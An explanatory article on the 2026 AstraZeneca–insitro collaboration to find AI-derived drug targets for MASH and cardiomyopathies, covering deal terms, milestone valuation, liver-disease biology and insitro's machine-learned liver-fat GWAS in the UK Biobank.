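# The AstraZeneca–insitro collaboration to find drug targets for liver and heart disease with AI

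## Background: drug targets, two groups of diseases and two companies

On 15 October 2026, the British drugmaker AstraZeneca and insitro, a California biotechnology company that uses machine learning to look for the causes of disease, announced a multi-year collaboration. They aim to develop treatments for MASH, a severe liver disease, and for cardiomyopathies, which are diseases of the heart muscle. AstraZeneca pays $40 million upfront, according to *AstraZeneca strikes $40 million AI drug discovery deal with insitro* (Wingrove, 2026). insitro can earn up to about $1.46 billion more if the work reaches agreed milestones, plus a single-digit percentage of sales of any resulting medicine. insitro does the early research, and AstraZeneca runs and pays for any trials in people.

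### From target to medicine

A target is a gene or protein that a drug acts on to change a disease. Drug discovery usually starts with choosing one. Researchers then try to validate it by switching the gene off, or turning it up, in cells and in animals, and checking whether the features of the disease change as they expected. If so, chemists and biologists look for a molecule that acts on the target. It may be a conventional pill, an antibody or a short strand of RNA. They make and test many versions, comparing how strongly each acts, how long it lasts in the body and what harm it does. The version they settle on is the development candidate, which the company will prepare for trials in people. That preparation includes testing the drug's safety in animals and working out how to manufacture it.

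In phase 1 trials, researchers give the drug to a small number of people, often healthy volunteers, to learn what dose is safe. In phase 2, they test it in patients, typically up to a few hundred, for early signs of benefit. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients, and measure an outcome that regulators accept as a basis for approval.

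A mistake about the target can go undetected through most of this sequence. Researchers induce a version of the disease in cultured cells and in mice fed a fatty diet, and a drug may correct that version without helping people. Phase 1 mostly measures safety. Phase 2 trials are fairly small and short, and often rely on laboratory measures. A molecule can therefore work as designed at every step and still fail in Phase 3 because the target has too little influence on how patients fare. By then the company has paid for years of chemistry, for manufacturing and for its largest trial. Developing a better molecule for the same target would not solve the problem, as it might if only the molecule were flawed.

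Companies may not learn until a late-stage trial whether acting on a drug target helps patients, as AstraZeneca was reminded in July 2026. Its drug eplontersen, sold as Wainua, lowers production of transthyretin, a protein that can build up in the heart. In a Phase 3 trial with 1,432 patients, the drug produced "large and sustained reductions" in the protein but did not meet the goal of reducing cardiovascular deaths and repeated cardiovascular events, according to BioWorld's *Ionis, AZ shares down on unexpected Wainua flop in cardiomyopathy*. AstraZeneca's shares fell more than 9% on the morning of the news. The result does not settle whether transthyretin is a bad target, since regulators have approved other medicines that act on it, but it took a trial of that size to show that lowering the protein with this drug was not enough in these patients.

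Sharon Barr, who heads biopharmaceuticals research at AstraZeneca, told Wingrove that choosing new targets is "one of the hardest things we do across research and development". She also gave a commercial reason for looking early, which is that competitors can read about a target once it appears in a major journal. These two concerns are in some tension, because few outside groups have tested a target that nobody has published.

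### From liver fat to liver cancer

MASH is the dangerous form of a much more common condition, metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease (MASLD). People with MASLD have excess fat in the liver, at least one of five metabolic problems (excess weight, raised blood sugar, high blood pressure, high triglycerides or low HDL cholesterol) and no other cause for the fat, such as heavy drinking. Until 2023, MASLD was called non-alcoholic fatty liver disease (NAFLD), and MASH was called NASH. Older papers and some regulatory documents still use those terms.

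*Metabolic dysfunction associated steatotic liver disease* (Reinson, Bilson and colleagues, 2026) describes two main sources of the fat. When fat tissue can no longer store enough, or stops responding properly to insulin, it releases fatty acids that travel to the liver. The liver also makes new fat from carbohydrates, a process called de novo lipogenesis, which runs too fast in people with obesity and related disorders. Liver cells store the surplus as droplets, but some of it turns into toxic by-products that damage the cells' internal machinery and provoke inflammation. A patient who has inflammation and cell injury as well as excess liver fat has MASH. The injury activates stellate cells, which lay down scar tissue. Over the years this scarring, or fibrosis, can spread until the liver has lost its normal structure, an end stage called cirrhosis. Cirrhosis can lead to liver failure, and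 each year roughly 0.7% to 2.5% of people with cirrhosis from MASLD develop liver cancer.

Most people with fatty liver disease (MASLD) do not progress to MASH. *Clinical Outcomes and Non‐Invasive Testing in Metabolic Dysfunction‐Associated Steatohepatitis With Cirrhosis*, a systematic review, gives estimates of 12% to 40% for the share who do, and the wide range suggests that MASH cases are hard to count. The disease can progress quickly in its later stages. According to the same review, about a fifth of patients with MASH and advanced fibrosis develop cirrhosis within two years.

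Estimates of how many people have MASLD vary widely. Reinson and colleagues give 38% of the world's adults for 2016 to 2019, up from 25% in the period to 2015, and *Metabolic Dysfunction-Associated Steatotic Liver Disease in Adults* (2025), a review in the medical journal JAMA, gives 30% to 40%. A global count for 2021, cited in *Improvement of Liver Fibrosis in Patients with MASLD Undergoing Pioglitazone Treatment*, is about 1.27 billion people, or some 16% of the world's population. Part of the gap arises because the 16% is a share of all people, including children. But 38% of adults would be around two billion people, so the methods must differ as well.

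MASH affects about 5% of the world's population, according to *Metabolic Dysfunction-Associated Steatotic Liver Disease (MASLD)*, a 2026 review. In *Estimated Burden of Metabolic Dysfunction–Associated Steatotic Liver Disease in US Adults*, Le, Tatar and colleagues (2025) used a simulation to project that MASLD would rise from 33.7% of US adults in 2020 to 41.4% in 2050. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), their estimates for MASH rise from 14.9 million cases to 23.2 million over the same period.

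The 2021 count attributes about 138,000 deaths worldwide to MASLD, roughly 97,000 from cirrhosis and 41,000 from liver cancer. Reinson and colleagues attribute about 33% of deaths among people with MASLD to heart disease, 23% to cancers outside the liver and only 7% to liver-related causes. Developers of a new MASH drug therefore have to identify the minority of patients whose livers are in real danger, and the drug ideally should not harm the heart.

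### How trials score a liver biopsy

Blood tests and scans can estimate fibrosis, but the reference method is still a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a sliver of liver through a needle and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. The pathologist grades disease activity and fibrosis separately. The activity score, from 0 to 8, adds up points for fat (0 to 3), inflammation (0 to 3) and ballooning, the swelling of injured liver cells (0 to 2). The fibrosis stage runs from F0 (no scarring) through F1, F2 (significant) and F3 (advanced) to F4 (cirrhosis). Fibrosis is the strongest predictor of death in people with MASLD, so a change of stage matters more than a change of a point or two in activity.

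Trials in patients who do not yet have cirrhosis generally use two endpoints, meaning results that the trial's planners fix in advance as the test of success. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed them in a draft guidance, *Noncirrhotic Nonalcoholic Steatohepatitis With Liver Fibrosis* (2018):

- **MASH resolution:** the steatohepatitis disappears and fibrosis does not get worse. The FDA defines resolution as an inflammation score of 0 or 1, a ballooning score of 0 and any score for fat.
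- **Fibrosis improvement:** scarring falls by at least one stage and the steatohepatitis does not get worse.

Suppose a patient starts at F3 with scores of 3 for fat, 2 for inflammation and 1 for ballooning. If a year later the scores are 2, 1 and 0 and the stage is still F3, the patient meets the first endpoint but not the second, and the liver is still fatty. If only the fat score had changed, dropping to 0, the patient would have met neither endpoint. So a company that starts from liver fat, as insitro did, needs a drug that not only removes fat but also reduces inflammation or reverses scarring to meet either endpoint.

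Both endpoints are stand-ins for what patients want to avoid: liver failure, cancer and death. The disease causes few symptoms for so long that a trial waiting for those events would take many years, as *Defining Improvement in Nonalcoholic Steatohepatitis for Treatment Trial Endpoints* (2019) explains. The FDA can therefore grant accelerated approval on biopsy results alone, but it expects the trials that will check for clinical benefit to be under way when the company applies, according to RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance on NASH drug development*. The two medicines with US approval for MASH, resmetirom and semaglutide, both have this conditional status, and only for adults with moderate to advanced fibrosis.

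The weaknesses of biopsy also affect the search for targets. It is invasive and expensive, so few people undergo one without a strong reason, and the needle samples such a tiny part of the organ that it can miss the worst damage.

### Cardiomyopathies

The other half of the collaboration concerns diseases of the heart muscle, rather than blocked arteries or faulty valves. In dilated cardiomyopathy, the main pumping chamber stretches and weakens. In hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, its wall grows too thick. In restrictive cardiomyopathy, the muscle is too stiff for the heart to fill properly between beats. The transthyretin disease in the eplontersen trial often takes this form, because clumps of misfolded protein build up in the heart. In arrhythmogenic cardiomyopathy, scar and fat replace muscle and disturb the heart's rhythm. All four can lead to heart failure or sudden death, but their causes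 differ enough that a target for one may be useless for another.

### Finding genes and silencing them

Researchers can use genes to test a target in people before anyone has made a drug. A person's inherited DNA is fixed at conception, so liver disease cannot have changed it. If people born with a less active version of a gene tend to have less liver fat, a drug that lowers the gene's activity might have the same effect.

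The standard tool is the genome-wide association study, or GWAS. Researchers collect DNA from many people, often hundreds of thousands, and measure a trait in each of them, such as liver fat. Then they take the genetic variants one at a time. A person carries 0, 1 or 2 copies of a given variant, and the researchers fit a line of the form

trait = *a* + *b* × (number of copies) + adjustments for age, sex and ancestry

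where *b* estimates how much the trait shifts with each extra copy. Because they repeat this for millions of variants, chance alone would produce a great many false hits at the usual threshold of 1 in 20. The convention is to accept only results with a probability below 5 × 10⁻⁸ under pure chance, which is 0.05 divided by a million, roughly the number of independent tests.

The result is a list of loci, places in the genome where variants are associated with the trait. A locus alone does not identify a drug target. Neighboring variants tend to be inherited together, so the variant with the strongest association may only be near the one that affects the trait, and a locus may contain several genes. Laboratory work has to establish which gene is responsible and whether a drug should raise or lower its activity. Each copy of a variant also usually has a small effect, which reflects a lifetime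 of slightly altered biology, whereas a drug is started in middle age and acts much more strongly.

Reinson and colleagues estimate that inheritance accounts for about half of the variation in MASLD. The best-known risk variant is in the PNPLA3 gene. But a GWAS needs data from many people, and there are far too few biopsies to provide it. In a company article on its liver work, insitro (2025) described this shortage as the main obstacle. Its solution was to use a model to estimate each person's liver fat from scans and blood tests. The GWAS then uses this estimate, called a machine-learned phenotype, in place of a direct measurement.

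If the evidence suggests that lowering a gene's activity would help, a gene-silencing drug can do it directly. Cells make a protein by copying its gene into messenger RNA and reading the copy. An siRNA drug is a short double strand of RNA. The cell keeps one strand and uses it to find and cut the matching messenger RNA. An antisense drug is a single strand that binds to the messenger RNA, and in the common design an enzyme then destroys it. With either drug, the cell makes less of the protein.

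Such strands are hard to get into the right cells. For the liver, attaching a sugar called GalNAc to the strand works well. The sugar binds to a receptor on the surface of liver cells, and the cells take in the receptor along with the drug. The biotech Alnylam uses GalNAc in four approved siRNA medicines, according to Fierce Biotech's *Eli Lilly delivers for AI-powered insitro to clear siRNA molecules’ path*, and insitro turned to Eli Lilly for the same kind of delivery technology. The antisense drug eplontersen also carries GalNAc. AstraZeneca could test this liver-directed drug against a heart disease only because the liver makes most of the body's transthyretin. Heart muscle lacks the receptor, so a drug for a target inside the heart's own cells would need another form of delivery.

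### The two companies and the terms of a deal

Daphne Koller, a machine-learning researcher and co-founder of the online-course company Coursera, founded insitro in 2018 and still leads it. Its platform, Virtual Human, trains models on human genetic and medical data and on experiments with lab-grown cells. In February 2026 insitro reported about $800 million in capital, including some $150 million in revenue from partnerships with Bristol Myers Squibb, Eli Lilly and Gilead. It had no drug in human trials in June 2026, when insitro (2026) presented mouse results for its lead liver program and said it hoped to start the first trial that year.

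AstraZeneca, based in Cambridge, England, is one of the world's largest drugmakers, with major businesses in cancer and in heart, kidney and metabolic disease. It has invested heavily in AI, mostly through partnerships, according to BioSpace's *AstraZeneca Makes Another AI Deal With $555M Algen Alliance*. The largest partnership listed in the article, with China's CSPC Pharmaceutical, could cost up to $5.3 billion.

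"Up to" in a figure like that one means that part of the total depends on later events. The partner receives an upfront payment on signing, whatever the research later yields. It receives a milestone payment only if an agreed event happens, such as the start of a trial, an approval or a certain level of sales. A royalty is a percentage of a drug's sales. Another recent AstraZeneca deal, for a lung drug from the Chinese company Chia Tai Tianqing, was worth up to $2.1 billion before royalties, with $200 million upfront and the rest dependent on milestones, according to BioWorld's *AstraZeneca nabs PDE3/4 inhibitor for COPD in $2.1B Sino deal*. Less than a tenth of that total was certain, even though the drug was already in late-stage development.

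## What AstraZeneca pays and what each company does

The $40 million upfront payment and the $1.46 billion in possible milestone payments add up to $1.5 billion. *AstraZeneca заключила сделку на $1,5 млрд для разработки лекарств с помощью ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, gives the same total and links to AstraZeneca's announcement.

*阿斯利康(AZN.US)加入“AI+制药”热潮* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界, gives a higher total of $1.86 billion. That total must be wrong, because the article lists the parts as $40 million and $1.46 billion, which add up to $1.5 billion. It also puts the upfront payment at about 2% of the deal, but $40 million is 2.7% of $1.5 billion.

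Royalties are on top of the $1.5 billion, so a very successful drug could bring insitro more than that. They apply to worldwide sales, according to Коммерсантъ. The companies have described the rate only as a single-digit percentage. On a drug with $1 billion in annual sales, insitro would receive $10 million a year at a 1% royalty and $90 million at 9%.

The $40 million that insitro is certain to receive equals more than a quarter of the roughly $150 million in partnership revenue it had reported by February 2026.

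### How the companies divide the work

insitro starts with the biology. It will combine its own data with AstraZeneca's to study what causes MASH and cardiomyopathies, 金融界 reports. The Virtual Human platform suggests which genes matter, and insitro can then test them in lab-grown cells. pharmaphorum's *AI in drug discovery and development* describes the aim as "predictive *in vitro* models", meaning cell experiments whose results forecast what would happen in a patient.

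AstraZeneca then has a say in which targets go forward. Wingrove writes that insitro will take "AstraZeneca-nominated targets" from discovery to the development-candidate stage. These might all come from a list that insitro produces, or they might also include genes that AstraZeneca's scientists already suspect play a role in disease. pharmaphorum reports that the partners will use the platform to find novel targets, which suggests that at least some will come from insitro's work. insitro could still earn nothing under this deal from a gene it believes in, if AstraZeneca prefers another.

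As well as searching for genes, insitro is responsible for finding a molecule that could become a medicine for each nominated target. It could identify the right gene and still fail to find a molecule that acts on it strongly enough, reaches the right organ and is safe enough to test in people.

Once there is a development candidate, AstraZeneca runs the trials and applies for approval. It also gets exclusive worldwide rights to market the programs selected in the collaboration, according to Kommersant.

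### What each company stands to lose

If insitro finds nothing useful, AstraZeneca loses the $40 million and the time its scientists spent on the project, which is a small loss for a company of its size. It risks more later, when it pays for drug trials. If a target turns out not to matter much in patients, those trials could cost far more than the upfront payment. AstraZeneca can limit this risk by reviewing the evidence before each trial and deciding whether to fund it.

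AstraZeneca pays milestones mainly when a program is going well, which protects it from paying insitro hundreds of millions of dollars for a target that fails early. But if the contract includes a payment for starting Phase 3, AstraZeneca would owe that money even if the trial then failed.

insitro is protected from the cost of trials, which is a considerable benefit for a company that had no drug in human testing as of June. In return it gives up most of the profit from a success. With a 5% royalty, it would receive $50 million a year from a drug selling $1 billion, while AstraZeneca would keep the other $950 million and pay the costs of making and selling the drug. insitro also has to spend scientists' time and laboratory capacity on the collaboration that it could have spent on its own drugs.

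AstraZeneca could drop a drug for reasons unrelated to the science. A competitor might get to market first, or AstraZeneca might decide to spend the money on another of its drugs. insitro would then miss the later milestone payments even if the target was good.

Unless it signs a partner for CTRO-1013, its own MASH drug candidate, insitro will have to fund the first human trial itself, but it will also own the result. The AstraZeneca deal, by contrast, lets insitro work on more liver targets, and on heart muscle disease, without raising the money for every trial.

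### Why AstraZeneca and insitro want new targets

AstraZeneca considers MASH and cardiomyopathies suitable for this approach because their causes are poorly understood. It told Wingrove that this is why both have lacked effective therapies. In a statement quoted by pharmaphorum, the company calls them "complex heterogeneous diseases", meaning that patients with the same diagnosis may be ill for different reasons. If so, a drug aimed at one cause might work well in some patients and do nothing for others, and the average result across all patients could hide the benefit.

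Sharon Barr wants to find targets before they are published, which is also a reason to do the research privately. She told Wingrove that once a target is in a major journal, AstraZeneca is "already a few steps too late". Working on targets this early means AstraZeneca and insitro will have to do more of the checking themselves. Pooling their data could help, particularly if they can find a genetic link in one company's data and confirm it in the other's. None of the reports covers whether they plan to do this.

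Barr's second reason was that pairing AI tools with experienced scientists lets AstraZeneca test fewer molecules in the laboratory and find effective ones faster. That benefit would apply to old targets as much as new ones. insitro has been working on this part of the process too, and recently teamed up with Eli Lilly to build models that predict how small molecules behave in living organisms.

Daphne Koller, insitro's chief executive, said in an interview reported by 金融界 that the great majority of AI drug discovery companies concentrate on the work that comes after choosing a target. In her view, the industry most lacks a deep understanding of disease and of where to intervene. Those companies are trying to reduce failures caused by flawed molecules, whereas insitro is trying to reduce failures caused by poorly chosen targets.

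Koller describes a real problem, but that doesn't establish that insitro can solve it. The strongest evidence would be a drug that acts on a target insitro discovered and helps patients in a trial, which insitro doesn't have yet.

Koller said the liver work could yield targets relatively soon because insitro's research on MASH is already fairly advanced, while the cardiovascular research may take longer. This is plausible, since insitro reports having found 480 genetic signals for liver fat and has taken one of the genes, IRS1, as far as a drug candidate. It can look for AstraZeneca's targets among the remaining signals if the contract allows it.

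Her forecast is about targets, though, and a medicine based on a new target would still be several years away. The companies have not said when any drug might reach the market, according to Коммерсантъ.

AstraZeneca already sells several heart drugs, and its chief executive, Pascal Soriot, wants to expand in heart and metabolic disease and eventually combine some of the company's medicines, 金融界 reports. But AstraZeneca stopped developing a MASH drug in mid-stage trials in 2025, and eplontersen's failure in a heart muscle disease this July surprised Wall Street analysts, according to Fidler (2026), in *AstraZeneca, Ionis drug fails big heart disease study in major setback*. The insitro deal won't fill those gaps quickly, because its drugs don't exist yet.

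### Terms the companies have not made public

The most important missing number is how many targets the deal covers. The maximum milestones would average $730 million per target if it covers two, but only $146 million if it covers ten.

Reports of the deal also don't include the milestone schedule or how much of the $1.46 billion is for development milestones and how much is for commercial ones. A payment for choosing a development candidate might arrive in a few years, whereas a payment for reaching a high level of sales might be fifteen or twenty years away, if it comes at all. It is also unclear whether AstraZeneca reimburses insitro's research costs. If it doesn't, the $40 million may have to cover several years of work on two groups of diseases, which might leave little profit.

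AstraZeneca has exclusive rights to the selected programs, but the reports don't state whether insitro may work on MASH or cardiomyopathies with another drugmaker during the collaboration, or whether it can keep developing targets that AstraZeneca turns down. The reports also don't mention CTRO-1013, so there is no reason to assume that AstraZeneca has acquired any rights to it.

If insitro trains a model on AstraZeneca's patient data and the model gets better at predicting which genes affect the heart, insitro would presumably like to use the improved model in its other work. AstraZeneca might object, since its data would then benefit a competitor. Contracts can deal with this by requiring separate copies of the model, or by letting insitro keep general improvements but not the data itself. The public terms don't show what these companies agreed. The right to reuse the model could matter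 more to insitro than a modest change in the royalty, because it would affect every later project that uses the platform.

The form of the drugs is also unknown. They could be pills, gene-silencing drugs or something else. This matters especially for the heart, because the sugar tag that carries gene-silencing drugs into liver cells doesn't get them into heart muscle. When AstraZeneca (2025) announced an AI research collaboration on "multiple targets" with China's CSPC Pharmaceuticals, it specified that the drugs would be taken by mouth.

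### What the milestones might be worth

Nobody outside the two companies can calculate the value of the milestones without the contract. The expected value of a payment is its size multiplied by the chance that it will be made. For example, a hypothetical $10 million payment with a 35% chance of being made has an expected value of $3.5 million.

Another AstraZeneca deal offers a rough guide to how insitro's milestones might be split between development and sales. In a research agreement with a subsidiary of CSPC Innovation, AstraZeneca pays $30 million upfront, up to $540 million in development milestones and up to $1.2 billion in sales milestones, according to 华尔街见闻's *石药创新：控股子公司巨石生物与阿斯利康签署合作、选择权及授权协议*. About 69% of those milestones depend on sales. A similar split for insitro would be about $460 million for development and $1 billion for sales, or $115 million and $250 million per program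 if the deal covers four programs on identical terms.

The table divides those amounts among seven events. All the payments and probabilities are assumptions. The probabilities are round numbers, and the lowest is for Phase 2, where a drug first has to show signs of working in patients.

| Event | Payment | Chance of getting here from the previous step | Overall chance | Expected value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
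| Development candidate chosen | $5m | 50% | 50% | $2.50m |
| Phase 1 starts | $10m | 70% | 35% | $3.50m |
| Phase 2 starts | $15m | 50% | 17.5% | $2.63m |
| Phase 3 starts | $25m | 30% | 5.3% | $1.31m |
| Drug approved | $60m | 50% | 2.6% | $1.58m |
| Sales pass a lower threshold | $50m | 50% | 1.3% | $0.66m |
| Sales pass a higher threshold | $200m | 40% | 0.5% | $1.05m |
| **Total per program** | **$365m** | | | **$13.2m** |

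Four programs would have a combined expected value of about $53 million, only about $13 million more than the $40 million upfront payment and 3.6% of the $1.46 billion maximum. Sales milestones make up more than two thirds of the maximum but only 13% of the expected value, because so few programs reach them.

If the four programs succeed or fail independently, there is about a 10% chance that at least one leads to an approved drug, and less than a one-in-a-billion chance that insitro collects every milestone payment. The programs would probably not be independent, since a flaw in insitro's approach could affect several of them at once, but the full payout would still be extremely unlikely.

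Waiting for the milestone payments reduces their value further. Suppose AstraZeneca chooses a candidate in year 3, starts the three phases of trials in years 4, 6 and 8, wins approval in year 12 and passes the sales thresholds in years 15 and 18. If insitro discounts future money at 10% a year, a fairly typical rate for a risky investment, the milestones are worth about $29 million today. On these assumptions, the upfront payment is worth more than all the milestones combined.

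Higher success rates would raise the estimate, but it would remain a small fraction of the maximum. insitro's main promise is that better targets will make drugs more likely to work in patients. If its methods doubled the Phase 2 success rate from 30% to 60%, the undiscounted value would rise from $53 million to about $71 million. It wouldn't double because about $34 million of the original estimate comes from payments insitro would receive before the Phase 2 results were known. A more generous set of assumptions, with 70% of drugs passing Phase 1, 50% passing Phase 2 and 70% of those in Phase 3 winning approval, gives about $94 million, or 6.4% of the maximum.

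Royalties would add to these figures. If an approved drug sold an average of $500 million a year for ten years and insitro received 5%, it would collect $250 million. With the original 2.6% chance of approval, the royalties on four programs have an expected value of about $26 million before discounting. A single blockbuster would bring in far more, so insitro's return depends heavily on the small chance that a drug sells very well.

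### Milestones that partners have actually paid

insitro has received milestone payments from another drug company. One of its *press releases* announced that Bristol Myers Squibb had paid it $25 million for reaching discovery milestones and for the selection of a first new genetic target for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. insitro can therefore earn milestone money early in drug development, for finding targets, before anyone knows whether a drug aimed at them will help patients.

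It is harder to say what share of promised milestone payments drugmakers eventually make. Companies advertise the maximum when they sign a deal, but they often keep the schedule confidential and don't always announce when a milestone has lapsed. insitro's $150 million in partnership revenue doesn't show this share either, because it combines milestones with upfront and other payments from three partners.

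Across the AI drug industry, the later payments remain largely hypothetical. According to an industry report cited by 金融界, about $60 billion has been invested in AI drug discovery since 2019, and about 175 AI-originated projects have entered human trials. None has yet led to an approved drug, so by that count no partner has paid an approval milestone or a sales royalty on one. The industry is young and many of the projects are still in progress, so some may still lead to these payments. For now, according to the same article, AI drug companies' partnership revenue depends heavily on upfront payments.

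## How insitro searched for liver-fat genes in 263,000 people

How much of the $1.46 billion insitro collects depends largely on whether it can find targets that matter in patients. Its search for genes that influence liver fat is the best-documented example of how it looks for such targets. When the search began, geneticists had DNA from hundreds of thousands of people but no liver-fat measurements for most of them.

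### Too few biopsies, too few scans

insitro worked with the UK Biobank, a research project that recruited about half a million British people aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010. It holds their DNA, blood test results and medical records. No study could biopsy the livers of so many mostly healthy people, and their medical records are a poor substitute. Somineni, Mukherjee and colleagues, in *Machine learning across multiple imaging and biomarker modalities in the UK Biobank*, a preprint that insitro's scientists posted in January 2024, compared the two for 23,658 participants who had MRI scans. According to the scans, 24% of them had more than 5.5% fat in the liver, the usual cutoff for a fatty liver. Only 2% had a diagnosis. A GWAS that relied on diagnoses would put most of the people with fatty livers in the healthy comparison group, and that would blur any genetic difference between the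 groups.

MRI measures liver fat well without a needle, but it is expensive. Fewer than 10% of UK Biobank participants have an MRI measurement of liver fat, according to *Trans-ancestral rare variant association study with machine learning-based phenotyping* (Chen, Petrazzini and colleagues, 2025). When insitro's scientists ran a GWAS on the MRI measurements alone, they found seven loci.

Measurements taken with a tape measure and scales aren't enough to estimate liver fat accurately either. *Composite trait Mendelian randomization reveals distinct metabolic and lifestyle consequences* used 14 simple body measurements to estimate 57 aspects of body composition. The estimates were good for many of them, but not for liver fat.

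### Estimating liver fat without a liver scan

insitro's answer was to train models on the people who had MRI scans and then use the models to estimate liver fat in people who didn't. Somineni and colleagues did this separately for each of three kinds of data.

The first was DXA, a low-dose X-ray scan that doctors mostly use to measure bone density but that also shows where the body stores fat. The scientists had both a DXA scan and an MRI measurement of liver fat for 28,908 people. They took a neural network that already recognized objects in ordinary photographs and trained it further on 23,126 of the DXA scans, with the MRI result as the correct answer. They used 2,890 scans to choose between two network designs and kept 2,892 for the final test. In that test, the estimates had an R² of 0.63, meaning that they accounted for 63% of the variation in MRI liver fat. In a second test group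 of about 2,800 people, the R² was 0.65.

To find out what the network relied on, the researchers covered parts of the images and retrained it. R² stayed at 0.58 or higher when the liver area was visible but fell below 0.34 when it was covered. So the network used the liver itself, although the shape of the rest of the body also carried some information.

The second kind of data was 188 blood measurements of metabolites (fats, amino acids and other small molecules). The third was 37 routine measures, including blood counts, liver enzymes, cholesterol and body size. For these data, they used a model that adds up the results of many small decision trees. The estimates were much rougher, with an R² of 0.34 for metabolites and 0.37 for the routine measures. Part of the error may reflect real change in the liver, because participants gave blood years before their scans. The typical gap was ten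 years in Chen and colleagues' analysis of the same biobank.

The rougher models could cover more people because nearly everyone in the biobank had taken the routine tests. After excluding relatives and people without white British ancestry, the scientists had DXA estimates for 46,461 people, metabolite estimates for 82,138 and routine-measure estimates for 262,927. This last group is the 263,000 people in insitro's accounts of the work. For most of them, the liver-fat figure was calculated from blood tests and body measurements.

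### From estimates to loci to genes

The scientists then ran a GWAS on each set of estimates, testing up to 10.9 million variants with a model of the form

estimated liver fat = *a* + *b* × (number of copies) + adjustments for age, sex, ancestry, weight and height

This is the usual GWAS equation with the estimate in place of a measurement, so *b* is the variant's effect on the estimate, which may differ from its effect on liver fat.

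The researchers merged signals within a million DNA letters of each other into one locus. The DXA estimates yielded 15 loci, the metabolites 55 and the routine measures 314. Many overlapped, leaving 321 distinct loci, 312 of which the preprint describes as new.

insitro now puts the number of liver-fat loci at 480, compared with "15 or so" known before. The figure comes from the company's November 2025 article, which describes a somewhat different procedure from the preprint's, combining MRI, DXA and blood data into a single estimate for each person. insitro repeated the number in a June 2026 press release and called the gene IRS1 the strongest of the 480 signals. Neither document lists the loci or reports how closely the combined estimate matches MRI. insitro also presented its IRS1 work as a poster at a liver conference in 2025 and as a talk at a diabetes conference in 2026. Of these accounts,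 only the preprint is detailed enough for outsiders to check, and it supports 321 loci rather than 480. The combined estimate may well be better than the separate ones, but most participants were never scanned, so their estimates can't include scan data.

The comparison with 15 also favors insitro. Somineni and colleagues took that number from two large studies of measured liver fat and diagnosed disease. They also mention an earlier study by Miao and colleagues, which estimated disease status from blood tests and body measurements and reported 94 loci. Chen and colleagues write that GWAS have found "dozens" of loci for liver fat and metabolic dysfunction. insitro wasn't the first to report more than 15 loci, though it still reported several times more than any of these other groups.

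To work out which gene at each locus is responsible, scientists look for clues such as a variant that alters a protein or one that changes how active a nearby gene is in the liver. *Integrative genetic and liver transcriptomic analyses identify TRIB1AL as a target* (2026) used the second kind of clue, combining a GWAS of 16,532 patients and 1.24 million other people with measurements of gene activity in liver samples from 504 people. It singled out TRIB1AL, a neighbor of TRIB1, the gene the locus is usually named after.

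Some of insitro's loci contain genes with an obvious connection to liver disease. One is near the gene for the hormone FGF21, and others are near the genes for two of its receptors. Drugs that imitate FGF21 had already done well in mid-stage MASH trials, but Somineni and colleagues knew of no earlier genetic evidence supporting those drugs. Another locus contains MLXIPL, a gene that helps control how much new fat the liver makes from carbohydrates. insitro then tests its candidate genes in liver cells, as it did with IRS1.

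### What an imperfect estimate is worth

Geneticists use the rule of thumb that *N* estimates of a trait give a study about as much statistical power as *N* × *r*² direct measurements, where *r* is the correlation between the estimate and the true trait.

Suppose a variant explains a small share *q* of the variation in liver fat. In a GWAS of *N* people with direct measurements, the variant's test statistic averages about 1 + *Nq*, and it has to exceed roughly 30 to pass the 5 × 10⁻⁸ threshold. If the GWAS uses estimates instead, and the variant affects the estimate only by changing liver fat, its correlation with the estimate is *r* times its correlation with liver fat. The share of variation it explains is the square of the correlation, so that share shrinks from *q* to *r*²*q*. The test statistic then averages about 1 + *Nr*²*q*, the same as in a GWAS of *Nr*² people with direct measurements.

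With 263,000 people and an assumed *r* of 0.7, the estimates would be as informative as about 129,000 MRI scans (263,000 × 0.49). A variant that explains 0.03% of the variation in liver fat would then have an average test statistic of about 40 and would usually pass the threshold. With the 23,658 actual scans, the average would be about 8, and the GWAS would almost certainly miss the variant. An *r* of 0.7 is somewhat optimistic, because the preprint's R² of 0.37 for routine measures corresponds to an *r* of about 0.61. At that value, the estimates would be as informative as about 97,000 scans.

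All of this assumes that each variant affects the estimate only through liver fat. The errors in the estimate can be large, but they must be unrelated to the variant. If a variant directly changes one of the blood test results, it changes the estimate even if it has no effect on liver fat, and the rule doesn't apply to it.

The number of loci and the heritability reported in the preprint both suggest that many variants break this condition. Heritability here means the share of variation in a trait that common variants together explain. If the variants affected the estimate only through liver fat, the heritability of the estimate would be *r*² times the heritability of MRI liver fat (0.18). The table compares that expectation with what Somineni and colleagues found.

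| Source of the liver-fat figure | People | R² against MRI | People × R² | Loci found | Heritability expected | Heritability found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MRI | 23,658 | – | 23,658 | 7 | – | 0.18 |
| DXA scans | 46,461 | 0.64 | 29,700 | 15 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Blood metabolites | 82,138 | 0.34 | 27,900 | 55 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Routine measures | 262,927 | 0.37 | 97,300 | 314 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

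By the rule, the DXA and metabolite estimates are equivalent to about the same number of scans, yet the metabolite estimate yielded nearly four times as many loci. The heritability of the routine-measure estimate is also more than three times the expected value. The expected values are rough, because the MRI heritability is uncertain and the years between blood test and scan lower R². But even if the true R² for routine measures were twice as high, the expected heritability would be only 0.13. Much of the inherited variation in these estimates must therefore come from something other than liver fat.

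### Genes for body fat and blood tests

If the search picked up genes for other traits, it probably did so through the measurements that go into the models. In *Delineating Metabolic Dysfunction-Associated Steatotic Liver Disease and Comorbid Risk*, Ho, Xu and colleagues (2026) used UK Biobank data to find the best predictors of MASLD. These include body mass index (BMI), waist-to-hip ratio, liver enzymes, triglycerides and cholesterol. Each has its own genetic influences, so a GWAS on an estimate built from them may find genes for body fat or blood lipids that are then labelled liver-fat genes.

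How serious this is depends on whether the measurement is a cause or a consequence of liver fat. insitro scientists, including five who had worked on the liver-fat preprint, simulated both situations in *Causal considerations can deterimine the utility of machine learning assisted GWAS* (Mukherjee, McCaw and colleagues, 2025), which has eight authors. Estimates built from causes of the trait produced no extra false discoveries, but estimates built from its consequences could. The scientists also found that R² is a poor guide to how useful an estimate will be for genetics, because it doesn't distinguish inherited influences on the trait from environmental ones.

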